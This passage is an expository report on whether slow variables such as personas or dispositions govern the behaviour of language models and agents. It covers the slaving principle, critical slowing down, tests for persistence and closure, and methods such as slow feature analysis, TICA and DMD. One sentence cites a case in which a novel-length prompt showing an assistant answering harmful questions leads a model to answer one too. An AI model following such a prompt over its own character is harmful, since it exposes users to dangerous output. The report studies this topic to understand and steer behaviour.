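# Slow variables in learned agents: whether they govern behaviour and how to find them

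## What a slow variable is and where a learned agent could hold one

A slow variable is a quantity that changes much more slowly than the rest of a system and on which the rest depends. Ocean temperature is an example. Warming the whole ocean by one degree can take a thousand years, while the atmosphere warms by as much in a few weeks, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They found hidden patterns in the climate and in other complex phenomena* (2021), a popular account of that year's Nobel Prize in Physics. Wind, cloud and air temperature are fast variables, which adjust quickly to the slow variables and the incoming sunlight. A large gap between the two speeds is called a timescale separation.

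Such a gap lets a climate model give the average temperature and rainfall to expect in Stockholm in December, even though nobody can forecast the weather there on 10 December next year. The Academy compares climate to a person out walking and weather to their dog, off the lead. The dog runs in every direction, but its tracks still carry information about where the walker is going. The fast variables can also affect the slow one that governs them. Klaus Hasselmann, one of the laureates, showed that fast weather, treated as random noise, can produce slow variations in the ocean.

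We can also ask whether a few slowly changing quantities constrain what a trained AI system does. A chatbot in a long conversation, or an agent working through a programming task, produces thousands of words or actions, each partly random. The candidates for slow variables are dispositions (tendencies to behave a certain way across many situations), personas (the character a language model is expressing at a given moment) and objectives. If some of these are slow variables, an observer could predict much of the system's behaviour by measuring a few numbers, without following every word, and might be able to change that behaviour too.

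### Networks, activations and training

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic, arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers learned during training. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a given input. A language model is a network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The context is the text the network takes in, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the model's own earlier output. The context window is the maximum length of the context.

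Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part (also "MLP"), which processes each token position separately. Both add their results to a list of numbers kept for that position, called the residual stream. *The residual stream has a geometry of time*, a write-up of an experiment on a small Google model, points out that this stream has two time axes. One runs from layer to layer while the network processes a single token, and the other runs from token to token. The slow variables in this report change slowly along the second axis, or along longer ones.

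A recurrent network carries a fixed-size list of numbers, called its recurrent state, from each step to the next and updates it each time.

Training usually comes in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at each training step to make the model better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset or with a reward. In reinforcement learning, a reward replaces the example text. The network acts and receives a score, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Game-playing agents are often trained by reinforcement learning alone.

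Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-8 correction needs only 65,536. Adapters are relevant to slow variables because they confine a change in behaviour to a small, inspectable set of numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained on the activations of another network. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of features f, then rebuilds x from f. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the number of features in use, so only a few features are active at once, and people can often name them ("legal text", for example). The usual version handles each token position separately, so it has no built-in preference for features that stay active across many positions.

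### Three places to store something slow

Medrano, Friston and Zeidman (2023), in *Linking fast and slow*, a review of methods for modelling the brain, start from a general equation that also helps here:

dx/dt = f(x, u, θ)

The state x changes at a rate that depends on the state itself, on the input u and on the parameters θ. Parameters can be viewed as states that change infinitely slowly. In a recurrent agent, x is the recurrent state, u is what the agent observes and θ is the weights. In a transformer, the text largely serves as x, since each new token is added to the input for the next one.

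An agent's weights are variables only during training. In ordinary use they do not change, so on the scale of a conversation they are fixed parameters. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes this in terms of update frequency, which is infinite for a transformer's attention, because it responds to every new context, and zero for its feedforward blocks. Weights can explain why one model differs from another, but they cannot alone explain why the same model behaves differently from one task to the next, or changes halfway through a task. They can still determine which slow variables exist and how those variables change.

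Some models change their weights during use. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of model memory, lists designs such as Titans that update some of their parameters. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Jiajun Fan and colleagues, 2026), a model with 27 billion parameters adjusts its own weights, and one test was to repair a broken version, according to a commentary by Stephen Downes (2026). "Frozen during use" is false for a system like that, but it is still a good description of most deployed models.

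Recurrent state is the second store, and designers can make it as slow as they like. The agent in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026) has three recurrent cells with time constants τ of 5, 30 and 100. Each cell's update rate is α = Δt/(τ + Δt), where Δt is the length of a step. In the standard form of such a cell, the state moves a fraction α of the way towards a new value at each step. If Δt is 1 and we ignore feedback through the cell's own connections, then after 20 steps the fast cell retains about 3% of a disturbance, the middle one 52% and the slow one 82%. A network can therefore hold a slowly changing state, but a long memory built in by hand need not govern the agent's behaviour.

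Some current language models also have recurrent state. Mamba and its successors carry a fixed-size state, and hybrids such as Jamba mix recurrence with attention. Zhoubian and colleagues describe such a state as a compressed summary that can span very long sequences, at the risk of losing detail. A plain transformer has no equivalent, because its cache of activations from earlier tokens grows with the text and can be rebuilt from the text and the weights.

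The remaining place for a slow variable is text. A persona described in a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) stays in the context for the whole conversation. So does every reply the model has given, and an agent's written plan may steer hundreds of later actions. Text can also outlast the conversation. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents with frozen weights an external memory, a product of their own company. After each simulated customer-service conversation at a bank, the agent wrote down a lesson that it could look up in later ones. When the agent received the correct solution after each failure, the success rate of one model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 25% to 40%. Mistral Large also beat its baseline when it used Claude's notes, so what improved its performance was not in its weights. The notes contained banking procedure, which is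 quite different from a disposition, but the experiment shows that a lasting influence on behaviour can sit entirely outside the network.

Parameters and context have different drawbacks as stores. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues observe in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that changing the parameters can make a model forget other things it had learned, while learning from the context is quick and uses few resources but typically doesn't reach the performance that parameter updates can.

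### Slow relative to what

The banking agent's notes also show why a claim of slowness is meaningless without a time unit. The notes changed only after a conversation had ended, so they were constant from token to token within a conversation but kept changing from one conversation to the next.

Research on language models often measures time in tokens, reasoning steps, conversation turns or training steps. A reasoning step is a sentence or stage in the working that a model writes out before its answer, and a conversation turn is one message from either side. For an agent in a game or a simulated world, the equivalent of a token is one action.

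| Store | What changes it | Unit on which it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Training step |
| Recurrent state | Each new input | Token or action |
| Text in the context | New messages and the model's own output | Token, reasoning step or turn |
| Notes outside the context | Writing by the agent or its operators | Task or conversation |

Whether a quantity is slow depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns of 500 tokens each, for a total of 10,000 tokens, and no training steps. A quantity that takes 2,000 tokens to lose most of a disturbance is very slow compared with the choice of the next word, but it lasts only four turns, and someone who studies whole conversations would hardly call it slow. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) also defines update frequency in relative terms. It takes one step of the slow weights as the unit of time, and the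 frequency of the fast weights is the number of updates they receive within that step.

In *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*, a survey of what different sciences mean by computation, Jaeger (2020) notes that analysts can treat a higher layer's variables as constants when that layer is slower by about two orders of magnitude or more. They can then study the fast layer separately for each setting of those variables. The analysis becomes difficult when the gap in speed is smaller. Jaeger adds that a variable may be fast at one time and slow at another, which today's mathematics cannot handle.

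### Where the hypothesis comes from

The idea that slow variables govern behaviour is older than language models. Schöner (2019), in *The Dynamics of Neural Populations Capture the Laws of the Mind*, argued for it in the brain by analogy with a laser, where atoms emit light in step with a standing wave between two mirrors. The strength of that wave is the slow variable, and a physicist can describe the system with this one number instead of some 10²² atoms, a reduction known as the slaving principle. Schöner proposed that thought and behaviour work the same way. Single neurons change within milliseconds, patterns across populations of neurons take hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, and the slower patterns determine what the neurons do.

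Part of Schöner's evidence is that disturbing population activity changes behaviour, and part is that the brain generates most of its relevant activity internally. For example, visual experience stays steady even though the eyes jump about three times a second. This second argument depends on dense feedback connections that sustain activity when input is absent. Recurrent agents have such connections. A transformer has none within a single pass, and its only loop runs through the text it produces and the accompanying cached activations. The analogy is therefore much looser for transformers, the systems people most want to understand.

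Jaeger's survey links slow variables to artificial agents, largely by documenting a design habit. Researchers in neuroscience, robotics and machine learning "almost by reflex" give fast timescales to the parts of an agent near its sensors and motors and slow ones to its "higher" levels. This habit is not evidence that training would produce the same arrangement on its own. More usefully, Jaeger observes that slow collective quantities can arise among units that are all equally fast. An ordinary network with no slow parts could therefore still have slow variables, but researchers would have to find them by analysis.

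*A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* (Jan Kulveit, 2024) offered an early version of this idea for language models. It described a surface layer of near-reflexive responses to particular cues, a character layer that keeps the model's conduct consistent, and beneath both a "predictive ground layer", the general machinery for predicting text. Deeper layers can override shallower ones. For example, Claude might begin a sensitive topic in stiff, cautious language and relax once the context was clear. Kulveit based the account on many conversations, mainly with Claude, and gave no timescales or measurements, so it is best read as a hypothesis. Kulveit also warned that such frameworks tend to be self-fulfilling, because language models are so good at completing a pattern. Anthropic has since set out a related account, the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate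 many characters and later training refines one of them, the Assistant.

### The rival hypothesis

Perhaps no slow variable governs a learned agent's behaviour. On this view, the model computes its behaviour afresh from each input, and it appears steady because its weights are constant and its input barely changes. When a context of 10,000 tokens grows by one, 99.99% of the input is the same as before, so the output is similar too. Any internal quantity that looked persistent would then be a driven variable, one that seems slow only because its input changes slowly.

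The rival view has a fair amount of support. Behrouz and colleagues liken current models to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. The experiment on the residual stream found activation directions that persist over many tokens, but on web pages they mostly tracked the document's register, formatting and source, as that view would predict. Even Kulveit's essay describes a case that is difficult for the idea that a character governs the model's behaviour. If a prompt as long as a novel shows an AI assistant cheerfully answering harmful questions, the model may answer one too, following the prompt rather than its character.

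A quantity can depend wholly on the text and still be a slow variable. Ten thousand tokens of history might affect what comes next mainly through a few numbers that the network computes from them. Kelly objects in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models* that the usual picture of generation, as a series of draws that each depend on the context, cannot represent regimes that persist, thresholds between them, or a regime that is easier to enter than to leave. Researchers could look for each of these. The two views differ most clearly in what they predict for two conversations that are worded quite differently but have left the candidate variable, such as a persona measure, at the same value. If that variable governs behaviour, the conversations should continue in much the same way when the next messages are the same, whereas on the rival view the earlier wording will still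 make a difference.

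## Tests for a variable that is slow and governs the rest

An agent can behave steadily whether or not a slow variable governs it, so steady behaviour alone does not show that one does. Physicists faced a similar problem with lasers and fluids, and some of their methods also apply to learned agents. A system with only two variables is the easiest place to start.

### How one variable comes to govern another

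The physicist Hermann Haken developed the slaving principle from work on lasers. Haken's standard example is a pair of equations:

dq₁/dt = λq₁ − q₁q₂

dq₂/dt = −γq₂ + q₁²

On its own, q₁ would grow at the rate λ and q₂ would decay at the rate γ. Together, q₁ pushes q₂ up and q₂ holds q₁ back. Suppose γ is much larger than λ. Then q₂ settles before q₁ has moved much, and we can set dq₂/dt to zero, which gives

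q₂ = q₁²/γ

Anyone who knows q₁ can now work out q₂. Putting this value into the first equation leaves a single equation for the slow variable:

dq₁/dt = λq₁ − q₁³/γ

With λ = 0.1 and γ = 10, the growth and braking terms balance at q₁ = 1, where q₂ = 0.1. (There is a mirror-image solution at q₁ = −1, and q₁ = 0 is unstable.) If we disturb q₂, the excess shrinks as e^(−10t), so q₂ has a relaxation time of 0.1. If we shift q₁ by a small amount δ, the single equation gives dδ/dt = (λ − 3q₁²/γ)δ = −0.2δ, a relaxation time of 5. The slow variable therefore takes 50 times as long to recover as the fast one. Solving the original pair of equations gives relaxation times of 0.102 and 4.90, so the approximate times are off by about 2%.

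For any small positive λ, q₁ settles at √(λγ) with a relaxation time of 1/(2λ). That time is 50 when λ is 0.01 and 500 when λ is 0.001, and it grows without limit as λ approaches zero, while the fast time stays near 0.1. Physicists call this critical slowing down. At λ = 0, q₁ still returns to zero, but no longer exponentially. With γ = 10, a disturbance of size 1 takes 15 time units to halve and 495 to fall to a tenth. A system can therefore be slow because it is close to a tipping point, even if none of its components is slow.

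This is also why the slaving principle works best near an instability, where the gap between the two speeds is widest. Haken's 1983 chapter *Nonlinear Equations. The Slaving Principle* extends the elimination to systems with very many variables near instabilities. The principle still holds with noise, but in a weaker form. According to Medrano and colleagues, the slow variables then determine the probability of each value of the fast variables, and this relationship does not change over time. Because a language model samples each token at random, this weaker form is the one to look for there.

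Even when q₁ governs q₂, q₂ also acts on q₁. *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?* (Haken, 2017) gives the example of a concert audience that falls into rhythmic clapping. Each person follows the shared rhythm and helps to produce it, but one person who claps out of time hardly changes it.

### Relative phase in finger movements

Researchers have applied most of the tests below to one human behaviour, rhythmic finger movement. In experiments by J. A. Scott Kelso, people moved their two index fingers in anti-phase, bending one while straightening the other. As the pace rose, they switched involuntarily to in-phase movement, bending both together. They did not switch back when the pace fell, and people who began in-phase never switched.

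Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements*, offered a mathematical account of the switch. Their model has one variable, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 for in-phase movement and π for anti-phase. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, write the model in its simplest form as

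dφ/dt = −sin φ − 2k sin 2φ

where k gets smaller as the fingers move faster. Near anti-phase a small deviation changes as e^((1−4k)t), so the relaxation time is 1/(4k − 1). In the model's own time units this is 0.5 at k = 0.75, 1 at k = 0.5 and 5 at k = 0.3. It becomes infinite at k = 0.25, and at faster paces the deviation grows until the fingers switch. The relaxation time near in-phase is 1/(1 + 4k), which stays finite at every pace.

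Haken, Kelso and Bunz built the model to reproduce the switch, so the switch is weak evidence for it. Fuchs and Kelso point out that the model's predictions about what happens before the switch matter more. As the switch approaches, people should recover more slowly from a nudge (critical slowing down), and relative phase should fluctuate more. Experimenters disturbed the movement at different paces, measured the recovery and found both effects. A rival theory, in which the brain replaces one stored movement program with another, predicts neither effect.

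The model also made a prediction about deliberate changes. Kelso, Scholz and Schöner (1988), in *Dynamics Governs Switching Among Patterns of Coordination in Biological Movement*, asked four people to change pattern when they heard a tone. Going from in-phase to anti-phase took about twice as long as going the other way. The researchers kept the model's values from earlier experiments on involuntary switching and added one term for the person's intention. The model then gave average switching times of 0.85 seconds to anti-phase and 0.41 seconds to in-phase. They had chosen the strength of the new term to get times of roughly the right size, so the model's success was in predicting the difference between the two directions.

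Experimenters calculate relative phase from the finger movements, so it is partly true by definition that the movements change when the phase does. The testable claims are the predictions about timing and recovery. A persona score calculated from a model's replies would have the same weakness.

### Six tests

Haken's 2017 criteria for an order parameter include three checks. The variable should react to disturbances more slowly than the parts do, changing it should change the parts, and changing a few parts should barely affect it. A learned agent needs more checks, largely because its input keeps changing. Below, z is the candidate variable, measured once per time unit.

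**Persistence.** The autocorrelation C(n) is the correlation between z now and z after n steps. If it shrinks by the same factor ρ at every step, then

C(n) = ρⁿ, with relaxation time −1/ln ρ

A ρ of 0.99 gives a relaxation time of about 99 steps, and a ρ of 0.9 gives about 9. A candidate fails if C(n) drops to nearly zero within a few steps. However, a candidate can easily pass this test only because it has been averaged over time. For example, a 50-token running average of pure noise has a one-step autocorrelation of 0.98.

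The length of the recording also matters. Kelso, Ding and Schöner (1992), in *Dynamic Pattern Formation*, consider a system with several attractors, states it returns to after small disturbances. To treat what they see as one attractor, observers must watch the system for much longer than it takes to settle back after a disturbance (the relaxation time), but for much less than the time it takes to wander among all its attractors.

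**Separation.** A variable can be slow without being much slower than everything else. To check, researchers can sort the system's states into groups and count how often it moves from each group to each other group in one step. The resulting table of probabilities is the transition matrix P. Its largest eigenvalue is always 1. Each further eigenvalue λᵢ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to Haken's λ) describes a pattern that fades with relaxation time Tᵢ = −1/ln λᵢ. For a single slow variable, the test is whether

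T₂/T₃ is much larger than 1

A system with eigenvalues of 1, 0.99 and 0.5 has relaxation times of 99.5 and 1.4 steps, a ratio of about 69. A system with eigenvalues of 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 has relaxation times of 99.5, 49.5, 32.8 and 24.5 steps. The second system fails the test because no clear gap separates the slow part from the rest.

Both systems have the same spectral gap, which is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue, or 0.01. A small gap therefore shows that a system has a slow process, but not that it has only one. It can still be a useful warning. In *Learning Metastable Dynamics*, Majumdar, Salamati and colleagues (2026) studied computer servers whose clients resend any request that goes unanswered for too long. These repeated requests add to the load, so an overload can outlast its original cause. The researchers fitted a linear model to simulated runs and used its largest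 eigenvalue to detect this kind of persistent overload from about 10% of the simulation time.

**Closure.** If z captures what matters, its present value should be enough to predict its future. The Chapman-Kolmogorov check compares the transition matrix counted over two steps with the one-step matrix multiplied by itself:

P(2) = P(1)²

A mismatch means that the past contains information that z has lost. Suppose a chatbot is either in or out of character and has a 99% chance of staying as it is from one turn to the next. A classifier labels each turn and is right 90% of the time. Consecutive labels will match 81.4% of the time. Squaring the one-step matrix predicts that labels two turns apart will match 69.7% of the time, but the actual rate is 80.7%. A label can therefore fail the check because of measurement error, even when a slow variable exists and the classifier is fairly accurate.

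Passing this test proves little on its own, because a series of coin flips also passes, as does a quantity that never changes. A stronger test compares what happens after two different histories that have left z at the same value.

The choice of variable also affects closure. In *Machine Learning for the identification of phase-transitions in interacting agent-based systems*, Evangelou, Giovanis and colleagues (2023) simulated 12,000 simple agents that are drawn towards their average position. That average alone describes the group well when the noise level is away from the point where the group's behaviour changes. An earlier set of equations needed at least four summary statistics to locate that point accurately. However, the long-term behaviour near it was still one-dimensional, and the researchers used a single variable found by their algorithm to locate the change at a noise level of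 1.837, against a true value of 1.890.

**Independence from input.** Give two copies of the system different histories, then feed both the same input and follow the difference in z:

D(t) = |z_A(t) − z_B(t)|

D shrinks with a long relaxation time if z is slow, but vanishes almost at once if z is a driven variable. For example, suppose dz/dt = −10(z − u), where the input u drifts over thousands of time units. z has a long autocorrelation because it follows u, but two copies given the same u agree after a few tenths of a time unit. If the system is partly random, the comparison has to use averages over many runs.

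The test is awkward for a transformer, because the conversation so far is both its history and part of its input. Experimenters can begin two conversations differently and continue them with identical messages. If the difference in z lasts, they can delete the openings from the context. If the difference then disappears, the text of the openings was maintaining it.

**Control.** Set z to a chosen value c and see whether behaviour b follows. Ideally,

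p(b | do(z = c)) = p(b | z = c)

where "do" means that the experimenter set the value. In words, behaviour should be the same as when z reaches c by itself. In Haken's system, moving q₁ from 1 to 0.5 makes q₂ fall from 0.1 to about 0.025 within a few tenths of a time unit, after which both climb slowly back.

If a variable governs a system's behaviour, changing the variable should change the behaviour. A thermometer fails this test, since moving its needle does not warm the room. A direction in a language model's activations could also fail if it reflects the model's tone without affecting it. The usual way to check is steering, which means changing the activations along that direction. But steering can also change behaviour in ways that never occur naturally, for instance by pushing activations so far that the text becomes incoherent. This shows that the network is sensitive to the direction,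 but is little evidence of the direction's ordinary role.

**Recovery.** Now disturb the fast variables and leave z alone. Their distance from the values that z sets for them should shrink quickly, which in Haken's system means

q₂ − q₁²/γ ≈ (initial distance) × e^(−γt)

If we double q₂ from 0.1 to 0.2, it returns with a relaxation time of about 0.1, and q₁ falls by only about 1% in the meantime. The candidate z fails if the fast variables stay where we put them, or if z shifts substantially with them.

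One way to run the recovery test on a chatbot is to insert an out-of-character sentence into one of its replies. Unlike a brief knock to a finger, the sentence keeps affecting the chatbot because it stays in the context. A fair comparison would need a second run in which the experimenters remove the sentence after a few turns. The test is also worth repeating under different settings, because steadily slower recovery may mean that a switch is near.

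### Four things that look alike

Several quantities can hold steady while behaviour changes, and the tests help to tell them apart.

| Quantity | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow variable | q₁ in Haken's equations | Returns slowly after a disturbance, even with the input fixed |
| Order parameter | Relative phase of the fingers | Takes different values in different regimes |
| Frozen parameter | λ and γ; a deployed model's weights | Nothing that happens during a run changes it |
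| Driven variable | z in the drifting-input example | Catches up with its input almost at once |

An order parameter is a slow variable near an instability, but it may not be further away. If we raise λ from 0.1 to 1 in Haken's equations, the two relaxation times become 0.36 and 0.14, and q₁ is no longer slow in any useful sense, though we can still use it to identify the system's regime. Conversely, a robot's battery charge falls slowly and may affect everything the robot does without dividing its behaviour into regimes.

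Researchers can easily mistake a fixed parameter for a slow variable when they pool data from runs with different settings. Evangelou and colleagues recorded their simulated agents at 18 noise settings. Two variables seemed necessary to describe the pooled data, but one turned out to be the noise setting, which was constant within each run. Pooling conversations from several models or system prompts could lead to the same mistake. Analysing each combination of model and system prompt separately avoids it.

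A control parameter is one that an experimenter deliberately changes, such as the pace in the finger experiments. Fuchs and Kelso stress that a control parameter acts in a nonspecific way, and the pace does not specify which pattern people should adopt. The sampling temperature of a language model, which sets how random its choice of tokens is, is also nonspecific. An instruction to be rude does specify the behaviour, so a chatbot that becomes rude afterwards may simply be following it, and the change is no evidence that a previous state became unstable.

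### When the reduction fails

Medrano and colleagues note that the centre manifold theorem, the main theorem behind the slaving principle, holds only near a fixed point. Some systems have a similar reduction that holds more widely, but there is no general way to prove that one exists. So a persona measure that passes every test in ordinary conversation could still fail under a very unusual prompt.

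The gap between timescales may also be too small. In Haken's equations with γ = 10, once λ exceeds 1.25 the two variables spiral towards their resting values together. Neither governs the other, and the single equation for q₁ gives the wrong shape of motion because it cannot oscillate. Kelso, Ding and Schöner doubted that living things generally have a large enough gap, noting that a neuron takes roughly 10 milliseconds to combine its inputs, while a whole animal can react in about 100. Their doubt is hard to reconcile with Schöner's later case for slow variables in the brain, and it is a good reason to measure the gap in artificial networks before assuming one.

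When the gap is small, the past starts to matter. The exact solution for q₂, once the effects of its starting value have faded, is

q₂(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−γs) q₁(t − s)² ds

q₂ depends on the recent history of q₁, with a weight that fades over a time of 1/γ. The approximation q₂ = q₁²/γ works because q₁ barely changes in that time. If q₁ changes a little faster, we can add the correction −2q₁(dq₁/dt)/γ² and still avoid keeping the history.

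Agents act in separate steps, and *Discrete Dynamics of Complex Systems* (Haken, 1997) extends the slaving principle to systems that change this way. It sorts the variables by whether the magnitude of their eigenvalue is below 1. The fast variables depend on the slow ones at a limited number of earlier steps, and in most applications a few terms are enough. This brings the theory closer to language models, but it still assumes smooth equations and a nearby instability.

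Corrections of this kind stop working when a system has relaxation times of every length, with no gap anywhere. Suppose that many hidden variables influence z and that their decay rates are spread evenly from zero up to some maximum. Adding up their exponential weights gives a total weight that falls off roughly as 1/s, where s is how long ago something happened. With such a weight, the period from 10 to 100 steps ago counts as much in total as the period from 100 to 1,000 steps ago. No cut-off is natural, and the equation for z needs a memory term that covers its whole past:

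dz/dt = f(z) + ∫₀^t K(s) z(t − s) ds + noise

Here K(s) is the weight given to the value of z from s steps earlier. A transformer could plausibly work this way, since its attention can reach any token in the context and nothing in its basic design makes the influence of old text fade at a fixed rate. Researchers could add more variables until the closure test passes. If that takes nearly as many variables as the conversation has tokens, the rival hypothesis is the better description.

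## Algorithms that extract slow variables from recorded activity

All six tests start from a candidate z. Researchers who don't have one can use an algorithm to search a recording of the system's activity for whatever changes most slowly. Most such algorithms come from neuroscience and molecular simulation, but a system with two signals is enough to show how they work.

Suppose an agent contains two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, which are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlations from one step to the next are 0.95 and 0.2, so their relaxation times are 19.5 and 0.6 steps. We can record only two activations that mix them:

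x₁ = s₁ + 2s₂

x₂ = s₁ + 3s₂

Neither activation looks slow, since their one-step autocorrelations are 0.35 and 0.275. Principal component analysis, a common way to condense many measurements into a few, doesn't help either, because it keeps the combination with the largest variance, and here 87% of that variance comes from the fast signal. *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction* (Pérez-Hernández, Paul and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in chemistry, giving the example of a floppy protein fragment whose largest motions are not its slowest.

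### Slow feature analysis

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, used a search for slowness to model how the visual system could learn to recognise an object wherever it appears. Signals from the retina change quickly as an object moves, while the object's identity changes slowly. Slow feature analysis takes a recording x(t) and looks for a function y = g(x) that minimises the average squared change

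⟨(Δy)²⟩, with mean 0 and variance 1

Without the variance condition, the best output would be a constant. If we want several outputs, each must also be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

The first step in our example is whitening, which replaces the recordings with combinations that have variance 1 and no correlation with each other. Afterwards no direction can appear slow merely because its numbers are small. The variances of x₁ and x₂ are 5 and 10 and their covariance is 7, so one suitable choice is

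w₁ = x₁/√5

w₂ = √5(x₂ − 1.4x₁)

Next we subtract each value of w₁ and w₂ from the one that follows it. The changes in w₁ have variance 1.3, those in w₂ have variance 0.4, and their covariance is 0.6. The matrix of these numbers has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.1. Slow feature analysis keeps the direction that belongs to the smallest eigenvalue, which is

y = (w₁ − 2w₂)/√5 = 3x₁ − 2x₂ = s₁

The fast signal cancels, leaving the slow one with an arbitrary sign. With real data, the variances are estimates, so the cancellation is approximate.

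Sometimes no weighted sum of the recordings is slow. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's illustrated guide, *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, shows a point that rocks quickly back and forth along a parabola while the parabola moves slowly up and down. The slow quantity is the point's height minus the square of its horizontal position. To find it, we add the recordings' squares and pairwise products to the list of recordings before whitening. The list soon becomes impractically long, with about 2.1 million items for a layer with 2,048 activations. *Gradient-based Training of Slow Feature Analysis by Differentiable Approximate Whitening* (Schüler, Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2018) avoids the fixed list by training a neural network to compute y.

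Wiskott (2003), in *Estimating Driving Forces of Nonstationary Time Series with Slow Feature Analysis*, tested the method on 6,000 values of a series that follows the rule

rᵢ₊₁ = (3.6 + 0.4hᵢ) rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)

where h is a hidden parameter that drifts slowly between −1 and 1. From three consecutive values of r at a time, the algorithm recovered h with a correlation of 0.997. Adding 10% noise to the series cut this to about 0.70. A second series tolerated noise much better, but on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, Wiskott found the results very unreliable.

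In this experiment h affects r, but r never affects h. The algorithm recovered a slowly changing outside influence, as intended, but this means that slow feature analysis cannot distinguish a system's own slow variables from those driven by its input. If we ran it on a language model reading a long legal contract, one of the first outputs could easily be a feature indicating that the text is a legal contract.

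### Time-lagged methods and Markov state models

Time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA) looks for the combination of recordings that correlates best with its own value τ steps later. Let C(0) be the covariance matrix of the recordings and C(τ) the matrix of covariances between the recordings now and τ steps later. The directions v solve

C(τ)v = λC(0)v

and each has an estimated relaxation time of −τ/ln λ. At a lag of one step our example gives eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.2. A signal with variance 1 and one-step autocorrelation ρ has an average squared change of 2(1 − ρ), which is 0.1 for s₁ and 1.6 for s₂. So without the squares and products, slow feature analysis and one-step TICA find the same directions.

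With perfect recordings, the choice of lag would hardly matter. At a lag of 10, the slow eigenvalue is 0.599, which again gives 19.5 steps. Now suppose we can measure s₁ only with added random noise of equal variance.

| Lag (steps) | Correlation | Estimated relaxation time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.299 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 0.038 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 17.2 |

At short lags the estimated time is far too low, because the noise looks like rapid forgetting. Longer lags reduce this error, but the correlations become too small to measure. In a recording of 1,000 steps, chance alone would shift the correlation at lag 50 by about 0.075, twice its true size. Researchers usually raise the lag until the estimated time levels off, but it may never level off if the recording is too short.

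A Markov state model divides the recorded snapshots into groups called states. *Improvements in Markov State Model Construction Reveal Many Non-Native Interactions* (2013) defines two snapshots as belonging to the same state if the system can move quickly between them. Counting the moves between states over a lag τ gives the transition matrix used in the separation test. The model yields long-lived states, the probabilities of moving between them and the relaxation times. It suits a system that jumps between regimes. Switching models also fit separate dynamics to each regime. When a Markov state model fails, the cause is usually a poor division of the snapshots. If one group contains snapshots from both sides of a slow transition, the model misses much of that transition.

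Researchers chose the number of states and the measurements by trial and error until 2013, according to *Variational Selection of Features for Molecular Kinetics*. That year, Frank Noé and Feliks Nüske published a principle for comparing the choices. Any imperfect guess at the slowest process has a shorter relaxation time than the process itself, so the guess with the longest time is best. Pérez-Hernández and colleagues used this principle to show that TICA gives the best approximation among all weighted sums of the chosen measurements. They recommend running TICA first and then grouping the snapshots by its outputs.

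The principle has conditions that a chatbot may not meet. It applies to exact averages, so the longest time estimated from a short recording may be due to chance. Pérez-Hernández and colleagues also assume a system in equilibrium whose motion has the same statistics forwards and backwards. Conversations have openings and endings, so we wouldn't expect them to look the same in reverse. A later method, VAMP, does not assume reversibility and is probably a better starting point for language models.

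### Koopman operators and dynamic mode decomposition

Suppose a system moves from state x to state F(x) in one step, where F may be very complicated. Instead of following x, we can follow functions of x, such as x₁ or x₁². The Koopman operator K turns any such function g into its value one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even when F is not, so it has eigenvalues, and an eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is just below 1 decays slowly. K is difficult to work with because it acts on infinitely many functions.

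Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is a finite approximation. Its inputs are pairs of snapshots, each with the state now and the state one step later. The algorithm finds the matrix A that predicts the later states from the earlier ones with the smallest total squared error. In our example the best prediction is

next x₁ = 2.45x₁ − 1.5x₂

next x₂ = 2.25x₁ − 1.3x₂

The eigenvalues of this matrix are again 0.95 and 0.2. For each eigenvalue, DMD also returns a mode, the pattern that the corresponding signal makes in the recordings. The slow mode is (1, 1), because a rise in s₁ raises both activations equally.

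This pattern differs from the formula that measures s₁, which is 3x₁ − 2x₂, and the difference matters for the control test. Pushing the activations along (1, 1) changes s₁ but not s₂. Pushing them along the measuring direction, (3, −2), raises s₁ by 13 units for every 5 that s₂ falls. An experimenter who steers along the measuring direction would therefore disturb the fast signal too, and might attribute the result to the slow variable.

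A linear fit to raw activations can miss slow quantities such as the moving parabola. In a study of overloaded servers, Majumdar and colleagues trained a network to choose functions of the state for the linear fit. An encoder turned the state into a new list of numbers, a matrix moved that list forward one step, and a decoder turned the result back into a state. They fitted the average behaviour of many runs, and their theory requires that the system eventually forget its starting point. It is doubtful that a transformer meets this requirement, because its attention can reach any earlier token.

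DMD can also seem accurate only because neighbouring snapshots are alike. A fair test compares its error with the error from predicting no change.

### A study in which time runs through the layers

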